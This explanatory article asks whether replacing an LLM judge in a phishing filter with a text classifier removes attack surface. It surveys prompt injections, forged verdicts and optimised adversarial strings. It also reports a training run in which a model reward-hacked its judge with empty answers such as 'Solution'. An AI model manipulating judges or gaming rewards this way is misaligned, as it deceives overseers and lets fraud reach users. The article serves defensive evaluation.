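# Replacing an LLM judge with a text classifier: does it remove attack surface or only move it?

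## LLM judges, fine-tuned detectors and how attacks on them are measured

A company might filter its incoming email for phishing, which is fraudulent email that imitates a bank or an employer to collect passwords or money. The filter sends each message to a large language model (LLM) with a question such as "is this email phishing?" and delivers or holds the message depending on the reply. A general language model used this way is called an LLM judge. It is convenient because the company can change its policy by rewriting a paragraph of English. Its known weakness is that the fraudster writes part of the model's input and can add a line instructing the model to answer that the message is legitimate. Such a line is called an instruction attack, or prompt injection.

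An engineer now proposes replacing the judge with a detector, a much smaller model that the company trains on its own labelled emails and that returns only "phishing" or "legitimate". The engineer argues that attackers can't use instructions to manipulate a model that doesn't follow them. That may be true, but a fraudster can still misspell words, rephrase sentences or add padding, and the detector may be easier to mislead this way than the judge was.

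The company is invented, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison it needs in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. They took phishing emails from a public corpus of 18,650 messages and sent the same emails, carrying the same attacks, to several LLM judges and to models built for filtering.

### How each design reaches a verdict

The detector starts by cutting the email into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An encoder, a language model such as BERT or ModernBERT that reads a whole text at once, then turns every token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers. Layer after layer recomputes these vectors so that each comes to depend on all the others, and "account" ends up with different numbers in a message about a suspended account than in one about an accounting course. From the token vectors the model forms a single vector h for the whole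 email. A classification layer, which is just one list of weights w and a constant b, converts h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If p reaches a threshold t, the filter holds the email.

Fine-tuning adjusts w, b and usually the encoder itself on emails that people have already labelled. The finished detector receives no description of its task. The labelled examples determine what counts as "phishing", so a change of policy requires new examples and retraining, which is why it is called a fixed-label detector. The technique is old, but it has become more attractive because encoders have improved. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words, and ModernBERT, released in December 2024, learned from 2 trillion tokens (Witteveen, 2026, *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions that only need a label*).

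The share of bad texts that a system flags is its true positive rate (TPR), and the share of harmless texts it flags is its false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold t raises both. The customary threshold of 0.5 can be useless. When Li and colleagues gave injected instructions to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta built to detect them, the median score was 0.002, and a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged none of them. Aiming for 1% false alarms, they moved the threshold to the 99th percentile of the scores on clean texts. Many clean texts shared the same score, so the actual rate was 4 to 5%. At that threshold, the larger of the classifier's two versions caught 64% of the injections. Anyone who replaces a judge with a classifier also has to choose a threshold, preferably by testing it on their own harmless mail.

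For the judge, by contrast, a program writes one long prompt with the policy and the question first, then the email, usually between markers that show where it begins and ends. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. A second program, the parser, then searches the answer for a label. Witteveen objects mostly to the expense of this method, but also notes that the last step can go wrong when the model drifts from the required format, adds commentary or refuses. The filter's designer has to decide what happens to the email in those cases. If the filter delivers any email for which the parser cannot read the answer, an attacker only needs to make the answer unreadable.

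The filter can take the judge's confidence from token probabilities if the service exposes them. Li and colleagues reached their judges through a relay that did not expose them, so they asked each model to write a probability into its answer, which they concede is weaker evidence.

An LLM judge receives the company's policy and the fraudster's email as one sequence of text, and it has been trained to act on instructions in text. The email can therefore include instructions that contradict the policy. Markers separating the two help only as far as the model follows them. The important difference for an attacker is that a fine-tuned detector has no policy text for the email to contradict.

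### A third design, and one that is easy to misfile

A typed decision model sits between the two. The caller supplies a text and one or more questions, each with a finite list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for every answer without generating text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on such systems, stresses that the caller chooses the labels when making the request, whereas an ordinary classifier's labels are fixed at training. The email company could switch from "phishing or legitimate" to "phishing, advertising or legitimate" by editing one line.

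The first commercial example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened for early access on 15 September 2026. In its *Introduction* to the product, the company calls the text to be judged the "state" and describes three types of question. What it calls a Noul returns the probability that a statement is true. A Choice picks from a list, and a Score places the state on a rubric. Choices and Scores also return a confidence figure. For a Choice with n options, Li and colleagues give this figure as (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1), where p_max is the largest probability, so a two-option Choice with a largest probability of 80% has a confidence of 0.6. One call can carry several questions, and the model evaluates each in isolation.

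*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the founder's launch post, emphasizes that the model's output always has the right form. This is a real advantage over parsing because it prevents malformed answers. But a model that can return only "phishing" or "legitimate" can still return the wrong one. Jev also reads a question next to text that a stranger wrote, so its resistance to instruction attacks needs to be measured.

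TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data. According to Tang and Zheng, the company describes it as "neither small nor an LLM". Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, tried to infer the design from 10,000 calls to the service and argued for a causal backbone, meaning a network in which each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, as in models that generate text. If that is right, Jev is not an encoder, but TypeSafe has not confirmed it. Open imitations of Jev show that the interface reveals little about the underlying architecture. According to Witteveen, SemIf reads option probabilities out of an unmodified general language model, while Laya uses ModernBERT. The published attack measurements discussed here are for Jev 1.13.0. TypeSafe AI later announced version 1.14.0 in *Jev: For the builders AND dreamers*.

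Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety filters, is more confusing because it is a text-generating model fine-tuned for classification. Li and colleagues count it among the "purpose-built classifiers" because of that fine-tuning. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read a prompt containing a list of forbidden categories and a conversation. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, followed by any categories violated. A filter can use the probability of that first token as a score. To make the model depend on the listed categories, the researchers deleted the violated ones from the prompt in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". Later versions still write their verdicts as text. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card states that the model "acts as an LLM", and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*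 page describes text output for version 4.

So "purpose-built" and "non-generative" are separate properties, and a company that swaps its judge for Llama Guard has acquired only the first.

| Design | Reads a policy or question with the text | Writes its verdict as text | When someone chooses the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | At each request |
| Llama Guard | Yes | Yes | At training, adjustable in the prompt |
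| Typed decision model | Yes | No | At each request |
| Fixed-label detector | No | No | At training |

### What the attacker controls

A filter's attack surface is everything an attacker can influence that can change the verdict. For the judge, this includes the email's text, both as evidence and as possible instructions, and the written answer that is passed to the parser. A fixed-label detector lacks some of this attack surface, but the engineer's argument also requires that what remains is no easier to exploit than before.

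Instruction attacks would stop working whether the swap removed attack surface or only moved it, so rerunning them on the new detector can't show which happened. That requires testing other attacks, such as altering characters or substituting words. If the swap removed attack surface, no other attack would work better on the detector than it did on the judge. If the swap only moved it, some other attack would get more phishing through than before, and a fraudster free to choose the method would lose little.

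Measuring an attack requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what they can do. Our fraudster writes the subject, body, displayed sender name and links, but cannot edit the company's prompt, its threshold or the software around them. If the company retrains on messages that users report, the fraudster may also be able to influence the training data. Li and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker writes the judged content but not the developer's questions.

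Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the detector's weights can calculate which change to the email lowers p the most. This is realistic whenever a company deploys a public model unmodified, since the attacker can download the same file. An attacker who sees only probabilities has to experiment, but can tell from a drop from 0.93 to 0.88 that an edit goes in the right direction. An attacker who sees only the decision learns just whether the test message arrived. For Jev, Li and colleagues treat an attacker who also knows the questions as the realistic default, because TypeSafe publishes a recommended list. Their strongest attacker buys access to the model and prepares attacks offline. An attacker cannot buy access to a detector that a company trained privately and keeps in-house, and may have to build a copy and hope that attacks transfer, meaning that those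 that work on the copy also work on the original.

The last part is the query budget, the number of verdicts an attacker may request. A fixed attack is written in advance and needs no queries. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a change, checks the verdict and keeps the change if it helped. Li and colleagues allowed their adaptive search eight queries per text, which is a modest budget. An attack result is hard to interpret if the budget isn't reported. Faster filters help adaptive attackers, who can make more attempts in the same time.

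An attacker might try to get a bad email delivered, or might push ordinary mail into the review queue until the reviewers stop looking carefully. The measures below concern the first kind of attack.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

ASR = (decisions correct without attack and wrong under attack) / (decisions correct without attack)

The restriction to decisions that were correct before the attack matters. If the filter would have delivered an email anyway, its delivery is not a success for the attacker. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in typed decision models, a changed decision is not always an error, because the change may correct a wrong first answer. It therefore limits attacks to questions that the model answers correctly without an attack, judged against audited reference answers.

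But ASR by itself can't tell the company how much phishing its staff will receive. For that it needs the total miss rate:

total miss rate = 1 − TPR × (1 − ASR)

The filter flags a share TPR of all phishing emails when nobody attacks. Under attack, a share 1 − ASR of those emails stays flagged. The filter delivers all other phishing emails.

Suppose 1,000 phishing emails arrive, and the company tests an instruction attack and an attack that substitutes words. All the numbers are invented.

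| | Flagged without attack | ASR, instruction attack | Delivered | ASR, substituted words | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 800 | 25% | 400 | 5% | 240 |
| Detector | 600 | 5% | 430 | 30% | 580 |

The instruction attack succeeds one-fifth as often against the detector as against the judge, but the detector still lets more phishing through (1 − 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.43, against 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.40 for the judge) because it missed 400 of the 1,000 emails before any attack. If the fraudster substitutes words instead, it misses 580. A better detector that flags 850 of the 1,000 before any attack, with the same two attack success rates, would miss 19% under the instruction attack and about 40% under word substitution. In that case the attack surface has clearly moved, because the fraudster can switch to word substitution and get about as much phishing delivered as with the instruction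 attack on the judge.

The overall miss rate also depends on how many phishing emails carry an attack. If only one in ten does, and the fraudster uses whichever method works better on each system, the judge misses 22% of phishing emails and the first detector misses about 42%. Nearly all of the detector's misses are ordinary failures that the attacks didn't cause.

The formula assumes that an email missed without attack stays missed under attack. That is usually reasonable, but an attack can also make a text look more suspicious. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a statement about the text's purpose raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A detector that holds all mail has an ASR of zero and misses nothing, so a comparison between two systems is meaningful only if their false alarm rates are similar, or at least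 reported with the result.

ASR is calculated only over the emails a system flagged correctly, so each system is scored on a different set. A detector that catches only the crudest phishing may get a misleadingly low ASR because crude phishing is hard to disguise. The set can also be small, which makes the ASR imprecise. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev flagged 62 of 100 phishing emails, and the highest ASR they measured against it, 29%, has a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 40%.

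### Changes that are not the attack's doing

An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same email even when nobody is attacking it. A system's noise floor is how often its decisions change when the input doesn't. Li and colleagues measured it by sending 200 texts from a content-moderation task and 200 emails to each system two more times, unaltered. The LLM judges changed their decision on between 1.5% and 8.6% of the repeats, depending on the model and the task. Jev changed its decision on 1.0% of the moderation texts and none of the emails, and Llama Guard 3 was also stable on the emails. Tang and Zheng collected other measurements of Jev that are of the same order, such as 4 changed labels out of 510.

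An ASR of 5% is evidence of an attack against a filter that always gives the same decision on the same text, but not against a judge that changes 8% of its decisions on repeats. For a strict comparison, the floor should count only bad texts that go from flagged to delivered, as ASR does, but the figures above include harmless texts and changes in both directions. The floor should also count changes in decisions, not in raw scores. Jev's severity score on the moderation task differed on 75% of repeats, but rarely by enough to cross a threshold.

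An attacker can also exploit noise. If each copy of a phishing email had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, sending ten copies would give the fraudster about a 40% chance of getting at least one delivered. In practice, verdicts probably change mostly on borderline emails, so the chance would be lower for most emails and much higher for a few. Resending the same email doesn't help against a detector that always gives the same answer, but that consistency makes it easier for the attacker to test how changes to an email affect the verdict.

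The other check is whether the edit is answer-preserving, meaning that the altered text should still get the same label. An appended instruction normally passes, because the false link and the request for a password are still in the email. An edit that garbles the link fails, because the recipient can no longer fall for the message and a filter that delivers it has made no important mistake. Some edits fall between these cases and need a human reader to judge them. In Li and colleagues' moderation tests, the strongest attack rewrote a harmful request as a request for a general explanation, and it reversed 56% of the blocks by one LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra. They add that allowing such a message isn't necessarily wrong, since what it now asks for may do little harm.

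Machine-made edits can also fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues had a language model translate harmful requests into Chinese, but it silently refused 43% of them, so many of the supposed attacks presumably no longer contained the harmful request. With these translations, Jev let through 8% of the requests it had blocked in the original and the LLM judges let through 23 to 38%, so the typed design appeared clearly better. With complete translations, all six systems let through between 8 and 14%, too close together to rank.

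## Testing the LLM judge with instructions hidden in the text

Before the email company replaces its LLM judge, it needs to know how easily a fraudster can manipulate the judge. Most published attacks target judges that grade summaries, chatbot replies or mathematical answers, not judges that filter mail, and many of the tested models are now old. The same mechanisms apply to mail filtering, though, and the tests help separate attacks that depend on the judge following instructions, which switching to a classifier would stop, from attacks that don't.

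### Why a line in an email can change the verdict

Suppose the judge can answer only "legitimate" or "phishing". The fraudster then wants to raise the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

log P(legitimate | policy, question, email) − log P(phishing | policy, question, email)

The company's policy and the fraudster's email are both to the right of the bar in the formula, which has no term for who wrote which words. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same construction for judges that pick the best of several answers, where the software joins the question and all candidate answers into one prompt.

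Developers train general models to act on instructions almost anywhere in the prompt, because users put them at the top, at the bottom or in the middle of a pasted document. The model therefore has to infer from wording and position which sentences are the company's instructions and which are part of the email. It can get this wrong, and the fraudster can keep changing the email's wording until it does.

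The crudest attack is a direct command to disregard the policy. A fraudster can also forge a verdict without giving any command, by imitating the marker that ends the email and adding what looks like the judge's reply. Models learn to continue a text consistently, so the forged reply makes the judge more likely to give the same verdict.

Other attacks do not impersonate the company or the judge. Some phrases happen to raise the grade of any text an attacker appends them to. A program can also search for a string of tokens that produces the desired verdict, and that string may look like nonsense to a human reader. Judges that grade answers also sometimes pass an answer with almost no content.

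### The attacks of 2024

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a single short phrase that would raise the grade of any text. They used 100 news passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and 60 dialogues with 6 possible replies each. The judge graded each text from 1 to 5, and where the model exposed its token probabilities they computed an expected score:

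score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

A greedy search found the phrases. A program appended each word of an English word list to a sample of 40 summaries, kept the word that raised the average score most, and then looked for the next word in the same way. FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, gave the scores. Four words raised the summaries' average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74, and a phrase found for the dialogues raised the dialogue scores from 2.93 to 4.63. An attacked summary had an average rank of 1.03 when compared with the 15 unaltered ones for the same passage. The phrases consisted mostly of rare superlatives and contained no instruction.

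The researchers then tried the phrases on models they had not used in the search. In the dialogue tests, the phrase for continuity transferred well to nearly all of them. Transfer was much weaker in the summary tests. The four-word phrase for overall quality raised the average score given by Llama 2 from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered Mistral 7B's from 1.92 to 1.83 and GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) overstate these results in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, where they write that the transferred phrases made larger judges "consistently assign maximum scores".

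When the judge had to say which of two texts was better, the phrases hardly worked. They raised the attacked text's average probability of winning from 50% to between 51 and 57%. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so a phrase had to make "A" more likely in one order and less likely in the other. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because when Raina and colleagues fixed the order, the judge was only slightly easier to attack, if at all. They recommended comparison as a defence.

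That defence did not hold against a stronger search. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, attacked judges that select the best answer from several candidates. Their attacker writes one candidate and doesn't know the others, so the method, JudgeDeceiver, practises on stand-ins. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a change in each token, to find a string that minimises

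L = L_aligned + α·L_enhancement + β·L_perplexity

L_aligned is low when the judge is likely to write the verdict the attacker wants. L_enhancement targets the token that names the attacker's candidate, so that the attack works wherever that candidate appears in the list. L_perplexity penalises unnatural text, which a filter might detect. The weights are α and β.

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the JudgeDeceiver attack succeeded in 89 to 99% of cases on average across four open models and two benchmarks, while the best handwritten injection reached about 40%. Strings optimised on Llama-3-8B, an open model, also worked on commercial models whose weights the attacker could not see, succeeding in 88% of attempts on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4.

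These results are out of date as measurements of particular models. A 2025 study by Maloyan and Namiot, which Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, still found average success rates of 50 to 68% against open models and 27 to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some of its attacks altered the judge's own prompt, which our fraudster cannot do, and those succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average than attacks in the judged text. By 2026, plain injections rarely succeeded against the judges that Li and colleagues tested. We have less reason to assume that optimised strings have weakened as much, because the attack studies in the 2026 review only cover models released in 2025 or earlier.

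### Answers with nothing in them

*Judging the Judges*, a 2024 study, found that some judge models accept dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure". In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the same weakness ruined a training run. They were training a model to solve problems, and rewarded it whenever an LLM judge accepted its answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and replied YES or NO. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting.

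The researchers then tested ten such responses on judges across five sets of questions. Some were only a space or a punctuation mark, and others were words that introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The table shows how often selected judges accepted them. The last column is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Fine-tuned to grade answers | Average accepted | Worst case |
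|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | No | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | No | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Yes | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | Yes | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | Yes, with empty openers as negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

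Larger models were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low acceptance rates and graded well, but acceptance rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of checking the response, a tendency that is stronger in large models. Zhao and colleagues treat their own explanation as a preliminary hypothesis.

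Three rows of the table come close to a controlled experiment, because Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on 160,000 graded responses reduced the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though the grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two-thirds of the empty answers. For Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled them as incorrect. These did not include any of the ten test responses, so the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

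The 2026 review concludes from this work that fine-tuned verifiers are "substantially more robust" than large general models. The table supports that for these two models, but General-Verifier, which is also fine-tuned, accepted one of the empty responses 87% of the time on one set of competition problems. All the fine-tuned judges in the table still generate text, so Master-RM's protection came from its training examples, not from losing the ability to write.

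### Fifteen attacks on twelve judges

Judges are hard to compare across these studies because each study used its own attack, task and prompt. RobustJudge, a 2025 testing framework, ran 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models. These included both closed commercial models and open ones, and some were fine-tuned for judging or trained to reason at length. The tasks included translation, summarisation, code, mathematics and factual recall. Al Masoud and colleagues give RobustJudge's main results.

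The Combined Attack, which was written by hand, was among the most successful. It combined special characters to break out of the judged text, an instruction to ignore what came before, and a forged completed answer. It succeeded every time against OpenChat-3.5, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the attack in response to the judge's output, succeeded 100% of the time against Qwen-2.5-7B and 90% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. Both attacks succeeded roughly 70% of the time against GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

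Judges of translations were also far easier to manipulate than judges of mathematics or logic, probably because fluent wording is part of a good translation but can't repair a false proof. A phishing filter's task resembles both, because the wording of an email is evidence, but so is a link to the wrong domain, which wording can't change.

Changing only the prompt template, meaning the fixed text around the judged content, shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A shift that large is not typical, but it is as large as many of the differences between models. A company could test its judge with a careless template, conclude that LLM judges are unsafe, and replace the judge with a classifier when rewriting the prompt would have achieved much of the improvement. It could also wrongly conclude that its judge is safe, since a template that resists one set of attacks may not resist another.

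RobustJudge also tested a commercial service, Alibaba's PAI-Judge. Its built-in defences stopped conventional attacks, but combining PAIR-optimised text with a long irrelevant passage raised the average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.0. A service that resists known attacks individually can therefore still be vulnerable to a combination of them.

### How much of the weakness needs an instruction

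Direct commands work only on a model that follows instructions, and forged verdicts work only on one that reads the email as part of a longer exchange. A fixed-label detector does neither, so replacing the LLM judge with one should stop both kinds of attack.

But neither the phrases that Raina and colleagues found nor the empty answers contain instructions. *Turning Bias into Bugs* describes BITE, a program that raises a judge's score by changing a text's style but not its meaning. It tries different edits and learns from the returned scores which ones work, without access to the model's weights. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive language raised judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average, and larger models were not much more resistant. The rewording attack that Li and colleagues used on GPT-6 Astra also contained no instructions.

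Attacks on the tokens need no instruction either. Al Masoud and colleagues describe one that inserts symbols into words so that the model splits the words into unfamiliar tokens. Across ten safety judges, it lowered the detection of unsafe text by 12% on average. Adding it to an existing attack lowered one judge's detection rate from 71.9% to 3.5%.

These attacks succeed because the judge treats some feature of the text as evidence for an answer when it isn't. A detector that can't follow instructions can still make this kind of mistake, though not necessarily about the same features. For example, if the legitimate emails in its training data are mostly long and formal, a long and formal phishing email may get a lower phishing score.

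Empty answers are the exception, regardless of either model's design. A student can get full marks by submitting a colon, but a fraudster gains nothing from a blank email because it contains no link to click. The instruction-free attacks that matter to the email company are those that leave the phishing message intact, such as added phrases, changes of style and altered characters.

As with Master-RM, there is some evidence that training for one narrow task helps. Raina and colleagues repeated their search on UniEval, an evaluator that other researchers had fine-tuned to grade summaries, and found it much harder to manipulate, except when it graded fluency. That exception suggests that specialisation leaves gaps. The experiment also didn't test how a phishing detector would do against someone who searches for its particular weaknesses.

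### What defences for the judge achieve

If the company keeps its judge, it can try to mark the boundary between policy and email more clearly. The usual markers, called delimiters, are easy to forge, because a fraudster who guesses them can write a closing marker and continue as if outside the email. The software can prevent this by removing the marker from incoming mail or by using special tokens that no email text can produce. Instruction-data separation goes further by training the model to act only on instructions in the part of the input reserved for them.

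The survey of defences in *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) describes separation as effective and fairly easy to implement but still relatively vulnerable. It adds that warnings in the prompt often do worse than other defences. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, persuasion still had an effect when the prompt contained countermeasures. Separation also has a limit that better training won't remove. Even a model that never mistakes the email for the policy has to read the email as evidence, so a misleading phrase inside the correct markers can still mislead it.

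Changes to the template can have much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to 0% on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. Without a question to solve, the judge could only compare the response with the reference answer. On general reasoning questions, where the reference answer often makes little sense alone, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

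Asking the judge to reason before answering and taking the majority verdict from five attempts was less dependable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. A template that protects one model can weaken another, so the company would have to repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Checking that a judge's verdicts agree with each other would not replace these tests. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became more consistent when they first wrote out an explicit rubric, but those judges were not under attack.

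Another approach is to screen the text before the judge reads it. One method measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable, as it should with a string of rare superlatives. Raina and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. At the best thresholds, the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged texts that were attacks, was between about 0.70 and 0.82. Their figures imply that the filter also flagged between 23 and 84% of the clean texts, depending on the attack phrase, which is more ordinary mail than a company could hold. Perplexity filters also did badly against JudgeDeceiver, whose strings are optimised to look natural. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the three detection methods tested on it missed between 40 and 100% of attacks.

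Another language model can do the screening. Wu and Maslowski asked three small models whether a text contained an injection, using 5,000 attacks from a public email injection contest and 330 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Gemma 3 12B caught 96% of the attacks but raised false alarms on 42% of the harmless prompts. Phi-4-mini raised false alarms on only 1% but caught just 17% of the attacks. They also built a version in which one model argues that the text contains an injection, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides. With Gemma, this cut false alarms to 26% but also cut the share of attacks caught to 74%. The harmless prompts were chosen to be difficult, so false alarms on ordinary mail should be rarer. But the attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker could look for wording that gets past both the screen and the judge.

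In RobustJudge, the two most effective defences were a language model used as a detector and retokenisation. The detector needed more computation. Retokenisation splits the text into different tokens from the usual ones, which breaks up strings that depend on an exact sequence, but it also made the judge less accurate on texts that nobody had attacked. Maloyan and Namiot got their best result with a committee of seven models with different architectures, which reduced the attack success rate to between 10 and 19%, while individual defences failed against 32 to 67% of attacks. An attack has to work on most of the committee's members at once, but the company pays for seven judgements per email.

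A small classifier can screen texts with much less compute. Sentinel, an injection detector with 395 million parameters, takes about 0.02 seconds per text and scored 97.6% on a benchmark published by its developer, Qualifire. Wu and Maslowski note that a similar detector from ProtectAI scored 65.2% on the same benchmark. A company that protects its judge this way already relies on a fine-tuned detector, and a fraudster who gets past that detector faces only the original judge.

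## Which inputs and outputs the swap takes away

The engineer wants to replace the judge with a "non-generative" model, which can mean a model that writes no text, one that reads no description of its task, or one that is an encoder. A BERT model fine-tuned on labelled emails has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse. Other replacements have only one or two, and each property removes a different part of the attack surface.

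### What each property removes

A model that only returns probabilities for "phishing" and "legitimate" gives the fraudster no written reasoning to steer and no answer format to break. When a judge reasons in writing before its verdict, each sentence depends on the previous ones, so an email that influences the first few can influence the verdict too. Returning only probabilities also means that no parser has to search the answer for a label. The open typed decision models guarantee a valid answer by discarding the scores of everything outside the permitted list. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested Jev and two open models and never got an invalid answer, even where one of them got most answers wrong.

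An email can change how a judge interprets its question without telling the judge to ignore it. For example, the email can claim that the company now uses the word "phishing" only for messages with attachments. The judge and the typed decision model both receive the question next to the email, so a claim like this can change how they apply the question. A fixed-label detector learned its task during training and reads no task description, so there is no question for the email to reinterpret.

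Having an encoder guarantees neither property. An encoder produces vectors, and the rest depends on what its developers attach to it. FlanT5, which graded the summaries in Raina and colleagues' experiments, passes its encoder's vectors to a second network that writes text. Laya and Von, two open imitations of Jev, attach a scoring layer to ModernBERT and write nothing, but they read a question and a list of options along with the text. Some models that write nothing are not encoders. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) covers 23 open configurations with Jev's interface, and most of the projects behind them fine-tuned Qwen, a family of text-generating models.

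| System | Writes text | Reads a task description | Encoder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jev-style model built on Qwen | No | Yes | No |
| Laya, Von | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned BERT detector | No | No | Yes |

Every design in the table still takes the email's content as input and has a threshold and a decision boundary. For the detector, the boundary is the set of vectors h for which p equals the threshold t. The fraudster needs a version of the phishing email whose vector falls on the side the filter delivers. With any detector that misses some phishing, the fraudster can look for such a version without writing any instructions.

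### The same attacks on different designs

If judges obeyed injected commands only because they write text, typed decision models would resist those commands. *JevAdvBench* tests this by sending the same attacks to models with different designs. Its 862 questions come from 71 scenarios, including customer support, content moderation and checks on an AI agent's use of tools. Most of the reference answers started as answers that Jev gave consistently in ten runs. Three language-model agents then labelled the questions without seeing those answers and agreed with nearly 99% of them. The reference answers are therefore probably sound, but because most of them came from Jev, they may inflate its 92.9% accuracy without attacks.

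The benchmark has twelve attack methods. Three reword the text by changing characters, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing a sentence. Three use background information, someone's opinion or flawed reasoning to support a wrong answer, and three use commands. The other three reorder the options, reorder the evidence or add wrong options that are nearly right.

For most methods, a language model proposed up to 24 edits at a time. A program sent each edit to Jev and returned the results to the language model, which used them to write the next batch. For a question with several options, the search tried to increase

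loss = (highest probability of any wrong answer) − (probability of the correct answer)

The decision is wrong when the loss is above zero. The search stopped once the loss reached 0.1 or the query budget ran out. Budgets ranged from 64 queries per question for paraphrases to 1,024 for character edits, and the whole search took about a million queries.

The language model sometimes changed the facts that a question was about, so the researchers had to check that each edit kept the correct answer the same. DeepSeek Flash, a language model, first voted three times on whether the reference answer still held. Every variant that had fooled any model then went through a stricter check, and GPT-6.1 had to confirm each rejection. This left 5,586 of 7,802 variants. The review affected the nearly right options most, many of which restated the correct answer. It kept only 19% of them and reduced their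 attack success rate on Jev from 38.4% to 8.3%.

The review is not very reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 52 of the successful attacks separately and agreed with the first check on 75% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14. For the stricter check, kappa was 0.41. The overall ASR on Jev is 46.3% with the review and 55.1% without it. If every rejected variant counts as a failed attack, the ASR falls to 32.3%, which still doesn't correct for invalid variants that the review kept.

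Random variation explains almost none of these successes. When the researchers re-sent unaltered questions that Jev had answered correctly, 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. They sent each attacked version three times and counted an attack as successful only if at least two answers were wrong.

They then sent the variants found on Jev to eight open models, without searching again. The table compares Jev with two encoders from these eight. The ASR columns pool the three methods of each kind, and the last column covers all twelve methods.

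| Model | Correct without attack | ASR, rewording | ASR, argument | ASR, command | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 92.9% | 13.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 53.8% |
| Encoder that reads question and text together (jevhome-ettin-1b) | 64.7% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 77.2% | 32.6% |
| Encoder that embeds them separately (jevhome-E) | 48.5% | 12.2% | 57.5% | 44.0% | 36.1% |

Instruction attacks can work on models that don't write text: commands flipped about three-quarters of the correct decisions by Jev and by the first encoder. In the first encoder, the vectors for the question depend on the words of the text, including the command. The second encoder computes the question's vector without seeing the text, so the text cannot change that vector. Commands still flipped 44% of its correct decisions, probably because a command to choose an answer contains the name of that answer, which can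 move the text's vector towards it.

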